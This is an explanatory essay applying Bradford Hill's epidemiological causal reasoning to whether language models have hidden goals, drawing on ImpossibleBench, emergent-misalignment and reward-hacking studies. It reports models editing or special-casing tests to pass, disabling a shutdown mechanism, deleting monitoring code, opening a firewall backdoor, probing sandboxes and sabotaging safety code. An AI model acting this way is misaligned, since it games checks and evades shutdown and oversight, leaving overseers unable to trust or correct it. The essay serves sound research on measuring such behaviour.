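# Exposure, outcome and hidden goals: applying Bradford Hill's causal reasoning to AI models

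## What does Hill's method do, and what is a model's goal?

The Bradford Hill viewpoints are nine considerations that epidemiologists weigh to judge whether an association between a suspected cause and a disease is causal. Austin Bradford Hill (1897–1991), a British medical statistician, set them out in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine. Artificial intelligence researchers now have a similar problem. When a language model deletes a safeguard or misleads its user, they want to know what caused it, and in particular whether the model has a goal that would lead it to do the same kind of thing elsewhere. Hill's reasoning looks useful here, but it starts from a cause and an effect that can be counted, and nobody observes a model's goal directly.

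### Hill's lecture

In 1965 Hill spoke to the newly founded Section of Occupational Medicine, whose members seldom had a theory to begin from. More often, a doctor noticed that a respiratory illness was common among people who worked in a certain dust, and then looked for what came before the illness. Hill's argument starts after this step, when two observed variables have an association too clear-cut to attribute to chance. Epidemiologists call the suspected cause the "exposure" and the event whose frequency they compare the "outcome". Hill asked when they may say that the exposure causes the outcome.

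Hill declined to discuss the philosophy of causation. He said "the decisive question" for preventive medicine is whether changing an environmental feature would change how often an undesirable event happens. Finding out how the change has its effect might take a great deal of research, but he thought doctors did not always have to wait for the results before acting.

His best example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, when national death rates predicted one such death, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the rates predicted a fraction of one. Deaths from other causes were close to the expected numbers. Cancers at other sites appeared on 11 death certificates against an expected 10 or 11, and all other causes accounted for 67 deaths against an expected 72. All the excess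 deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. For the years 1948 to 1956, Hill's colleague Richard Doll counted 48 deaths from lung cancer and 13 from nasal cancer, against an expected 10 and 0.1. The refinery had made certain changes in 1923, long before anyone suspected a hazard, and nobody had seen a nasal cancer in any man who first entered the works after that year. The substance responsible was still unknown when Hill spoke, but he regarded the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

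The nine viewpoints, with Hill's own illustrations where he gave a short one, are these:

1. **Strength.** How many times commoner is the outcome among the exposed? Chimney sweeps once died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils.
2. **Consistency.** Have different people found the association in different places and by different methods? For smoking and lung cancer, 29 retrospective and 7 prospective inquiries had.
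3. **Specificity.** Does the excess fall on particular people and a particular disease? In the Lancashire cotton mills, workers in the dusty cardroom had over three times the respiratory sickness of their workmates and no more sickness of other kinds.
4. **Temporality.** Which came first? A diet may lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease may lead to the diet.
5. **Biological gradient.** Does more exposure go with more disease? Among doctors, yearly deaths from lung cancer per 1,000 rose from 0.07 in non-smokers to 2.27 in those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.
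6. **Plausibility.** Does the biology of the day offer a way for the exposure to do this? It is helpful if so, but eighteenth-century biology had nothing to say about the sweeps.
7. **Coherence.** Does the causal reading conflict with the established facts about the disease?
8. **Experiment.** When people reduce or remove the exposure, does the outcome become rarer?
9. **Analogy.** Has something similar done similar harm? After thalidomide, slighter evidence would do against another drug in pregnancy.

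Experiment comes eighth in Hill's list. He thought it might give the strongest support of all but was only occasionally available. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected carcinogen, and when a disease takes decades to appear, they could not wait for the result, as *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* points out. Hill himself designed and led the first randomised controlled trial, of streptomycin against pulmonary tuberculosis, according to *Protocol*, the plan of a systematic review on face masks. His viewpoints are for the many cases in which researchers cannot run such a trial and someone must decide from observations alone.

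Hill's viewpoints help us judge whether any other explanation of the facts is as likely as causation, or likelier. They are not a checklist, although people have used them as one for sixty years. Hill said that he did not believe in "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" for cause and effect, and that no single viewpoint was indispensable. A recent review, *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?*, goes through nine "criteria", finds that five support a causal role for cannabis, and treats causality as more probable the more criteria are met. *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* (2025) objects to this kind of scoring and adding up, arguing that no algorithm can deliver a causal conclusion. An explanation becomes credible gradually, as it holds up against rival explanations.

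Hill was probably too lenient about temporality. Höfler (2005) notes in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* that temporality is indispensable in the individual case, since an exposure that came after the outcome cannot have produced it.

Höfler also gives the decisive question a more exact form, which epidemiologists have used as a standard since the 1980s. Take one person, *i*, at one moment. Let $Y_{i1}$ be what happens to that person under the exposure and $Y_{i0}$ what happens without it. The causal effect of the exposure on that person is the difference

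$$Y_{i1} - Y_{i0}.$$

If the outcome is death, recorded as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, a difference of 1 means that the person dies with the exposure and would have lived without it. Each refiner either worked in the chemical processes or did not, so one of the two outcomes, called the counterfactual, is never observed. Epidemiologists therefore estimate the average difference over a population instead of each person's difference, usually by comparing exposed people with unexposed ones. This works to the extent that the two groups would have had the same average outcome under the same exposure.

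### Confounders, mediators, modifiers and constructs

Often the groups would not have had the same outcomes, usually because of a **confounder**, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome that makes them occur together even if neither affects the other. Suppose that cyclists who wear helmets suffer fewer head injuries. The helmets may protect them, or careful riders may both wear helmets and avoid crashes. Höfler reports a way to tell these explanations apart. A helmet should protect only the head, so if helmet wearers also break fewer legs, carefulness probably explains some of the difference in head injuries.

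A **mediator** lies on the path between exposure and outcome. Contaminated milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases through bacteria that infected the drinker, so infection was the mediator. Hill used the case to warn against insisting on specificity, because before anyone knew about bacteria, the variety of diseases would have seemed to rule out milk as the cause. The case also shows that an investigator can be right that milk causes the illness without knowing the mediator.

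An **effect modifier** changes how strongly an exposure acts. Relatively few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium ever get meningitis. Whatever makes those few susceptible modifies the effect of carrying it. A study that ignored susceptibility might find a weak association in one population and a strong one in another, even if both findings were correct.

Every variable so far has been one that somebody could in principle record. A **latent construct** is a quantity that investigators cannot observe and must infer from other things. Schizophrenia is an example. No blood test detects it, and *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* concedes that there are no objective clinical criteria for psychotic symptoms apart from what patients report. A psychiatrist infers the disorder from indicators, which are observable signs such as hallucinations, delusions and disordered speech.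 Medicine studies the causes of such disorders, so the lack of direct observation does not by itself rule out a causal inquiry, but it adds the question of whether the indicators all point to one underlying thing.

### How a language model comes to act as it does

A language model is a computer program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by humans. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, but it is not yet specialized for a particular task. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with the kind of answer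 they want.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts. A procedure gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people, who usually choose between paired outputs, and the model learns to produce what they prefer (Tempest-Walters, 2025, *Toward AI epidemiology*). For programming or mathematics, software can do the scoring by running tests or checking the answer.

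The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model's behaviour still varies with what surrounds it. A company that deploys the model usually supplies a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. It may also wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and further instructions, and returns the result of each action to it as new text. A model in such a scaffold can pursue a task over many steps, and people then call it an agent. Two products may use the same weights, one to answer customers' questions and the other to run commands on a server.

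Developers choose a reward that stands in for what they want, and training favours whatever behaviour happened to earn it, so no one writes a goal into the model directly. Suppose two models both scored well at writing programs that pass a set of tests. One reliably fixes the program, while the other reliably makes the tests pass, which in training nearly always meant fixing the program too. Their scores could be identical, and they would behave differently only where there was an easier way to pass, such as editing the tests.

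### Goals, motives and mistakes

Saying that the second model has a goal means that something in it makes it act to bring about a certain result, here passing tests, across varied situations. If one way of getting that result is blocked, it tends to find another. A goal in this sense need not involve human-like wants or feelings. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, similarly defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. A motive, in the narrower sense, is the reason for one action. It may come from a lasting goal or only from the wording of one prompt.

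Some models may not fit even this modest definition. According to the same post, a model might hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another, or one circuit might drive a behaviour while a second represents a negative judgement of it. In such a case, "the goal of the model" might not refer to anything. So a goal is a latent construct in the psychiatrist's sense, with the added doubt that it may not exist.

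Reports of misbehaviour make it easy to confuse what a model did with the goal it may have had. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. It opens with a case that researchers at Alibaba reported in December 2025, in which one of the company's agents connected to an outside address, in effect opening a backdoor in the company's firewall. The connection is an observed event, which Hill could have put in a table. It is a further claim that the agent made the connection in pursuit of a goal. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in research on misaligned models, includes a checklist with a sensible rule for such cases: researchers should define words like "deception" by observable criteria, and leave out talk of intent unless they have strong evidence for it.

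We also need to know why a model behaved as it did, because the right response depends on the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors its actions. If the model was trying to make the system faster and didn't understand what the code was for, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. The post calls the first case a mistake, because the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and the second misalignment, because the system knew the action went against the user's intent and took it anyway.

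The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which a closer look suggested a benign explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, against an explicit instruction, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were confused about whether the problems or the shutdown instruction took priority. Once the prompt made the priority clear, the behaviour disappeared. Ten cases picked to make a point are weak evidence of how often alarming behaviour is innocent, but they show that a bad action alone does not establish that a model has a bad goal.

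A misaligned action in this sense does not necessarily reflect a misaligned goal. A model could knowingly break an instruction because one task made the shortcut attractive, and never do anything similar again. Both what the model knew at the time and what it would do in other situations are hidden, and evidence of its knowledge, which the definition requires, is not automatically evidence of a goal that would shape its behavior elsewhere.

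Hill ended his lecture by arguing that evidence for causation should be judged on its own merits, but that how much of it people need before they act depends on the consequences of acting. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong, but would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. By that standard, the company can install its filter on a suspicion. It would need a much better case that the deletion was deliberate before withdrawing the model or accepting a large loss of usefulness for the sake of security.

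### Has anyone put the two together?

Searches of preprint servers and the web up to November 2026 found no published work that applies Hill's viewpoints to the goals of an AI model. The searches were few and could have missed an obscure paper, but this use of the viewpoints is clearly not established practice. Anyone who wants to try it has to combine epidemiology, experiments on language models, and what psychologists know about measuring things they cannot see. The viewpoints have already been used well beyond research on factory work and smoking. *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health* mentions uses in psychiatry, behavioural science and health economics.

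Several works come close to this approach. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which AI is the exposure and human health is the outcome. For example, a teenager's use of a companion chatbot might affect depression. Tempest-Walters does cite Hill, as a precedent for acting on statistical patterns before anyone understands the mechanism. He proposes scoring the outputs of deployed systems on how well they agree with policy and with evidence, then looking for patterns in the scores. His proposal does not involve a model's goals.

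In the most closely related study, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, the epidemiologists Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models through the same 18 tasks, as a cohort study follows nurses or doctors through their lives. They counted an agent as "curious" when it opened a file in its task folder that the task did not need, and as "probing" when it went beyond its assignment, for example by searching the system outside that folder or trying something the environment blocked. After adjusting for the underlying model, the task and how far into the task the agent was, they found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when the agent had been curious earlier in the task as when it had not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.08 to 3.55, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no association to a large one.

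Hill starts from an association like this one, between two observed variables. Jiang and Colditz infer no intent from it and call it causal only under assumptions they cannot test with their data. A rival explanation is that some agents may have been more disposed to explore than others, and that disposition could have produced both the extra files and the probing. Adjusting for the underlying model accounts for whatever all agents on one model share, but not for differences that arose among them as they worked, for instance through the notes each agent carried from task to task. If such a disposition counts as a goal, that goal would be a confounder in this study.

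## What counts as the exposure, what as the disease, and where does the goal go?

The disposition to explore is a possible confounder in Jiang and Colditz's study because they compared two things that agents did. It would have a different role in a different comparison. A goal can be the mediator, the disease, the exposure or the effect modifier, depending on the question, and each role needs different evidence. The differences are easiest to see in a single case, the model that edits the tests instead of fixing the program.

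### The coding model

A software test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. Changing a test is often legitimate. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that coding agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 13% for everyone else. Much of this is presumably upkeep that developers want, so an investigator needs a case definition, the epidemiologist's rule for who counts as having the disease.

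In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a case definition into the tasks. They took ordinary programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written description of the program. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking one of these instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of the time when they had changed one expected result, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. Editing the tests was one of four ways to pass. A model could also, for example, write a program that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefine "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

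The goal in question is passing the tests, whatever that does to the program. It can go in four places:

| Place of the goal | Exposure | Outcome | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Training | Editing tests | Does this training make models edit tests, and does it do so by giving them the goal? |
| Disease | Training | The goal | Does this training give models the goal? |
| Exposure | The goal | Editing tests | Does having the goal make models edit tests? |
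| Effect modifier | Prompt or scaffold | Editing tests | Do these surroundings make a model edit tests, and why do they affect some models more than others? |

### Four comparisons

Suppose a company trains some models with a reward for passing visible tests and others with a reward from reviewers who read the program, then compares how often the two groups edit tests. It can observe both the training and the edits. If the first group edits more and the groups were otherwise alike, the training caused the difference. The training may have given the models a goal that led them to edit tests, which would make the goal a **mediator**. The company can establish the effect of the training without knowing whether this happened, just as doctors could conclude that the milk caused illness without knowing about bacteria.

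Predicting what the models will do elsewhere does require knowing the mediator. The LessWrong post *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that a model that is helpful because it prioritises the user's benefit will generalise differently from one that complies when it detects signs of monitoring. In our example, retraining might reduce the edits because the model now aims at a working program, or because it has learned to leave the tests alone when someone seems to be watching. A monitored trial could give the same result in both cases. It is harder to establish whether anyone can calculate how much of the effect passes through an unobserved goal.

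If the company asks whether training produces the goal itself, the goal is the **disease** and the edits are symptoms. The company then compares the proportion of models that have the goal in each group, so it must decide which models have it before making any causal claim. The definition of a goal suggests a diagnostic test, which is to block one way of getting the result and see whether the model finds another. Zhong and colleagues did something close to this when they let models read the tests but not change them. Cheating fell particularly in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests. This is some evidence that Opus 4.1 was not set on passing by any available means, although it may have failed to think of another way. Whoever makes the diagnosis should preferably not know how each model was trained, because that knowledge might lead them to look harder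 for the goal in the group they suspect.

People who explain an incident by saying that the model "wanted to pass the tests" are treating the goal as the **exposure**. They would have to compare models that have the goal with otherwise similar models that lack it. They can observe the edits but not the exposure, so they need a substitute for it, such as the model's answers to questions about what it is trying to do. An imperfect substitute weakens the association. Imagine that half of a set of models have the goal and edit tests in 80% of tasks, while the other half edit in 10%, a ratio of 8. If the substitute classifies three-quarters of each half correctly, the models it labels as having the goal will edit in

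$$0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 62.5\%$$

of tasks, and the rest in 27.5%. The ratio falls to about 2.3, and an investigator would greatly underestimate how much the goal matters.

Inferring the goal from the edits and then using it to explain them would be worse. The two would be perfectly associated, but only because the same observations supplied both variables, so the association wouldn't be evidence that the goal caused the edits. Evidence for the exposure has to come from something other than the outcome.

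Finally, an investigator can leave the model alone and change the prompt or scaffold. This compares the same model in different surroundings. Every variable is observable except the goal, which might be an **effect modifier**. Zhong and colleagues tried several prompts on a set of short programming tasks, in a scaffold where the models could see the tests but had no tools for editing them, so they could cheat only in other ways. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

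So the wording changed both models' behaviour, but by different amounts. On the larger tasks, giving models the option to stop and ask for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9% in GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% in o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some property of the models, like susceptibility in a patient, determined how much the same change affected them. That property could be a goal, but it could equally be how closely each model follows instructions. For this kind of reason, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) avoid the word "misaligned" in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study that varies twelve features of models' surroundings.

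A goal can modify the effect of a prompt only if the model had the goal before receiving the prompt. If the system prompt states that the model's goal is to pass the tests, the prompt may produce the goal, which would make the goal a mediator between prompt and behaviour.

### One causal graph, with rival paths

Epidemiologists often draw their assumptions as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) gives a deliberately simple example. One arrow runs from alcohol to active tuberculosis, by way of a weakened immune system. Overcrowding has arrows to both alcohol and tuberculosis, so it is a confounder.

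The graph for the coding model has an arrow from training to the goal and another from the goal to editing tests. Three other paths lead from training to editing, one through a habit, one through a misreading of the instructions, and one through a belief about the situation. The prompt and scaffold have arrows to the model's reading of its instructions, to its beliefs, and directly to editing, since a model cannot edit a file that the scaffold protects. The goal also has arrows to its other possible signs, such as what the model writes about its plans. The company's decisions shape both the training and the scaffold, so they confound any comparison between finished products from different companies.

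All four placements fit on this graph. If the goal is a mediator, the path runs from training through the goal to editing. If the goal is the disease, the path ends at the goal, and editing is one of its signs. If the goal is the exposure, training becomes a confounder, because it can produce both the goal and a habit that leads to the same edits. The usual remedy is to compare only models with the same training, but this fails if those models all have the goal or all lack it, as they may.

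The graph does not show how the goal and the prompt combine. To show how causes combine, Shimonovich and colleagues use a sufficient-component cause model, which epidemiologists draw as a pie. Each slice is a condition, and a complete pie is enough to produce the outcome. One pie for our example might contain the goal, a test that the model cannot pass honestly, and permission to change the test file. Another might contain the same permission and a belief that the test is out of date. Permission is in every pie, so removing it prevents every edit, but we cannot tell from this whether the model had the goal.

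Each of the rival paths can produce the same edit that a goal would. The first is **habit**. After reinforcement learning, a model might go on changing tests in familiar settings even when this no longer brings about anything it aims at. Psychologists can test for this difference between habits and goals in animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink, then let them drink for 45 minutes before a test in which pressing earned nothing. On one day the mice drank the flavour they had worked for, and on another a different flavour. An animal that presses to get the drink should press less after having its fill of that flavour, while habitual pressing should be the same on both days. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

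We could run a similar experiment on the coding model by telling it that the tests no longer count and that a reviewer will judge the program instead. The model should stop editing if it was doing so to pass the tests, and continue if it was editing from habit. But continued editing would not prove that it was a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter does not reduce the value of the outcome enough. The model might still be editing to pass the tests because it did not believe what it was told about the reviewer.

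**Misreading** is hard to rule out even with a complete transcript. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to update database software to use new setting names in place of old ones. The altered test expected the old name to take precedence when both were present. Opus wrote a program that passed the test, explaining that it was preserving "backward compatibility", a normal concern in software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

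In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7's belief that a test was wrong was probably correct. The test required two things to be different when they should have been the same. The model reversed the requirement, although the prompt had told it not to modify the tests, and added a comment explaining why the original made no sense in the programming language. Zhong and colleagues rightly count this as a violation of the instructions. But a model that cared only about correct software might also have replaced the wrong test with a right one, so this case cannot distinguish that goal from the almost opposite goal of passing tests.

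Showing that a model knew about the shortcut doesn't settle the question either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had exploited one. According to a language model that classified the agents' text, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned the validity of its method in 404 of these runs, so ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the 681. But in 291 of the 404, the agent named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. An agent might do this because it thought shortcuts were allowed, or because it knew they were forbidden but expected no one to object.

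### Who is the patient?

A rollout is one run of a model through one task, from the prompt to its last action. Researchers can easily produce ten thousand rollouts, but whether they should treat them as ten thousand patients depends on the exposure.

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, distinguish three units. The biological unit is what the conclusion is about, the experimental unit is what the investigator randomly assigns to a treatment, and the observational unit is what the investigator measures. The sample size is the number of experimental units. If a researcher gives a drug to pregnant mice and weighs the pups, the sample size is the number of mothers, not the number of pups. Pups in the same litter received the drug together and shared a womb, so they are not independent. Counting them as independent is called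 pseudoreplication. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 published animal experiments of this type and found that 46% made this mistake and only 22% clearly avoided it.

When training is the exposure, the training run corresponds to the mother and the rollouts to the pups. The company chose the reward once for the whole run, and every rollout uses the resulting weights. Any accident of that run, such as the order of the training data, affects all the rollouts. From ten thousand rollouts, we can therefore estimate precisely how often this model edits tests, but not how often another model would do so after the same kind of training.

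A standard formula shows how little the extra rollouts help. Suppose researchers repeat the training $R$ times and collect $n$ rollouts from each resulting model. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance in the true rate of editing between training runs, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between rollouts of the same model. The variance of their estimate of the average rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Rn}.$$

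More rollouts per model shrink only the second term. Suppose that models edit tests in 30% of tasks on average and that the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one training run and ten thousand rollouts, the standard error of the estimated average is still about 10 points. With ten training runs and a hundred rollouts from each, it falls to about 3.5 points, even though the total number of rollouts is a tenth as large.

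When the prompt is the exposure, the same rollouts can be a proper sample because they can meet the three conditions that Lazic and colleagues set for genuine replication: independent assignment, independent treatment and no mutual influence. The investigator can randomly assign each rollout to the loose or the strict wording and supply the prompt to each separately. The rollouts do not influence each other, since the weights stay fixed and a fresh rollout normally has no memory of earlier ones. Jiang and Colditz's agents carried notes from task to task, so they would not meet the third condition.

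Such a sample supports a conclusion about one model only. Lazic and colleagues imagine a researcher who shows a monkey a hundred pictures in random order while recording from one neuron. The sample size is a hundred and the statistics are valid, but they apply only to that neuron in that monkey. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to their paper, adds that repeated measurements of the same animal increase the risk of a false positive when the conclusion is about a larger population. The fall from 92% to 1% is good evidence about GPT-5. For a claim about language models in general, or about whether differences in their goals explain why they respond differently to a prompt, the sample size is the number of models. *ImpossibleBench* covers eight, seven of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one company may share data and methods, so the eight may not be fully independent.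 The tasks are also a sample, and thousands of rollouts on one task provide little evidence about behavior on another.

### When a training run happens once

How much this matters depends on how much training runs differ, and the evidence is mixed. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which researchers repeated the same training on small artificial language tasks. The models all scored above 99% on examples like those in training. On other kinds of examples, their accuracy ranged from near 0% to over 90% in the most variable case. This is worrying because a model's goals may also be visible only in unfamiliar situations.

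Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models that differed only in the random numbers used in training and compared their predictions of the next piece of text. The predictions diverged early in training, then slowly converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but two models could agree on almost every word and still differ in the rare situation where editing a test is the easiest way to succeed.

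Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured something closer to a disposition. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and looked for harmful answers to unrelated prompts, comparing each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They collected 720 answers from each fine-tuned model and, more importantly here, repeated the fine-tuning with a second random seed. Two models became significantly more harmful on both seeds, and three on only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference in average score on a ten-point scale was 0.99 on one seed and 2.06 on the other, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. If they had used only one seed, the conclusion about this model would have depended on which seed they picked. However, two runs are too few to show how much the true effect varies, and a significant result on only one seed doesn't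 prove that the effects differ.

Repeating a pretraining run is feasible only for small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found training generally consistent, with some outliers. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned, has 671 billion weights. Because of the cost, a company usually trains a frontier model only once. In the formula, $R$ is then 1, and the company cannot estimate the variation between runs.

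If a company in this position compares the rollouts in which the model edited tests with those in which it did not, it will miss any cause that all the rollouts share. Rose (1985) describes the same problem in epidemiology in *Sick individuals and sick populations*. If everyone in a population has the same exposure, studies that compare the sick with the healthy will fail to detect it and will find only markers of susceptibility. In a country where every adult smoked equally, such studies could not implicate cigarettes. Every rollout of one model has had the same training, so the comparison might pick out vague prompts and writable test files, but never the reward. Rose distinguishes the causes of individual cases from the causes of the rate at which cases occur. The company could learn why the model edited the tests in one task and not in another without learning why it edits tests so often.

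Comparing the model with its predecessor or with other companies' models introduces differences in training, but too many at once. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell from this result which change in training was responsible, and three models would be weak evidence even for someone who knew all the changes.

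A company can copy a model before the suspected exposure, fine-tune one copy with a reward for passing visible tests, and fine-tune the other with a different reward. It then comes close to observing both $Y_{i1}$ and $Y_{i0}$ for the same model, whereas for a human patient one of them is always missing. Random variation still affects each fine-tuning run, so the company needs several copies for each reward, and the number of copies is the sample size. Its conclusion will be about the effect of that reward on that starting model. If the company instead suspects something in pretraining, it has no earlier trained copy to go back to, and must either repeat pretraining or infer the effect from smaller models.

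## What do experiments on training show about the exposure?

Since early 2025, several research groups have fine-tuned copies of one model on different data and compared how the copies behaved, roughly as the company in our example would do. The results show fairly clearly that narrow training can have broad effects, but also that it is surprisingly hard to say what the exposure was.

### Insecure code

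**Emergent misalignment** is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found it by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and argued for eradicating humans.

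The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. As Schreiber and Goldstein point out, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% were on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. The lower figure is fairer because picking questions by their answers inflates the rate. Many later studies nevertheless use the eight questions.

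Betley and colleagues ran two important controls. In the first, they trained copies of the model on secure code. These copies stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the effect. The second control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. These models answered the unrelated questions normally, although they still wrote insecure code at a similar rate. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that rate.

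Both groups learned from insecure code, so the code alone can't explain why only one of them became misaligned. A plausible explanation is that someone who slips flaws into a program without saying so is probably malicious, and the training strengthened whatever in the model produces text like that person's. The same flaws are innocent when a teacher asks for them. Some researchers have linked the effect to internal features that resemble a malicious character. But the control shows only that the request matters, not how it produces the difference.

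### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the original result in the same model, GPT-4o, and found more misalignment on all six of their benchmarks. The largest increase was 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared three versions of each of four large models: the original, a copy trained on secure code, and a copy trained on insecure code. Training on insecure code made all four models less aligned.

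The effect is less reliable in other models. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models showed it on both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Size looks like an effect modifier here, although large and small models also differ in other ways. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights by training it on risky financial advice instead of insecure code.

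Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. They tested the models on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and left out any item on the subject of the training data. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so we can attribute the effect to the answers rather than to the prompts or fine-tuning in general.

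Domingues and colleagues also measured whether the models had become less capable, because a model that has simply become worse at answering questions may look misaligned. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so we can trust the overall pattern more than the result for any one model and dataset. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so equal rates don't show that the models learned the same thing from two training sets.

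The amount of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at intervals and looked for the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 but showed almost no sign of broad misalignment, which then rose sharply. The average across the affected runs was also 93%. Some harm may have begun earlier, because a difference can exist without being statistically significant. But a model can evidently learn most of the narrow task before the broad effect becomes visible, so two developers with the same data could get different results if one stopped training sooner.

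### Cheating in production training

Researchers wrote or collected the bad examples in all the experiments above. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead let a model develop bad behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is closer to the case of the model that edits tests. **Reward hacking** means getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. The researchers told a pretrained model about some possible hacks, either in prompts or through extra training documents. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these hacks.

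The model learned to hack, for example by ending the test program early with a signal that the tests had succeeded. At about the time hacking increased sharply during training, the model also began to do worse on misalignment tests unrelated to hacking. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When it worked as a coding agent on AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

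When the researchers prevented the model from hacking, the broader misalignment did not appear. This comparison separates the effect of hacking from the effect of reinforcement learning itself. The timing also fits a causal reading, though a third change in the model at the same point could have produced both the hacking and the misalignment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites recent evidence in describing reward hacking as "highly generalizable". It did generalise in this model. But the researchers supplied knowledge of the hacks and chose tasks where they would work, so the experiment shows what hacking can lead to and very little about how often ordinary training has this result.

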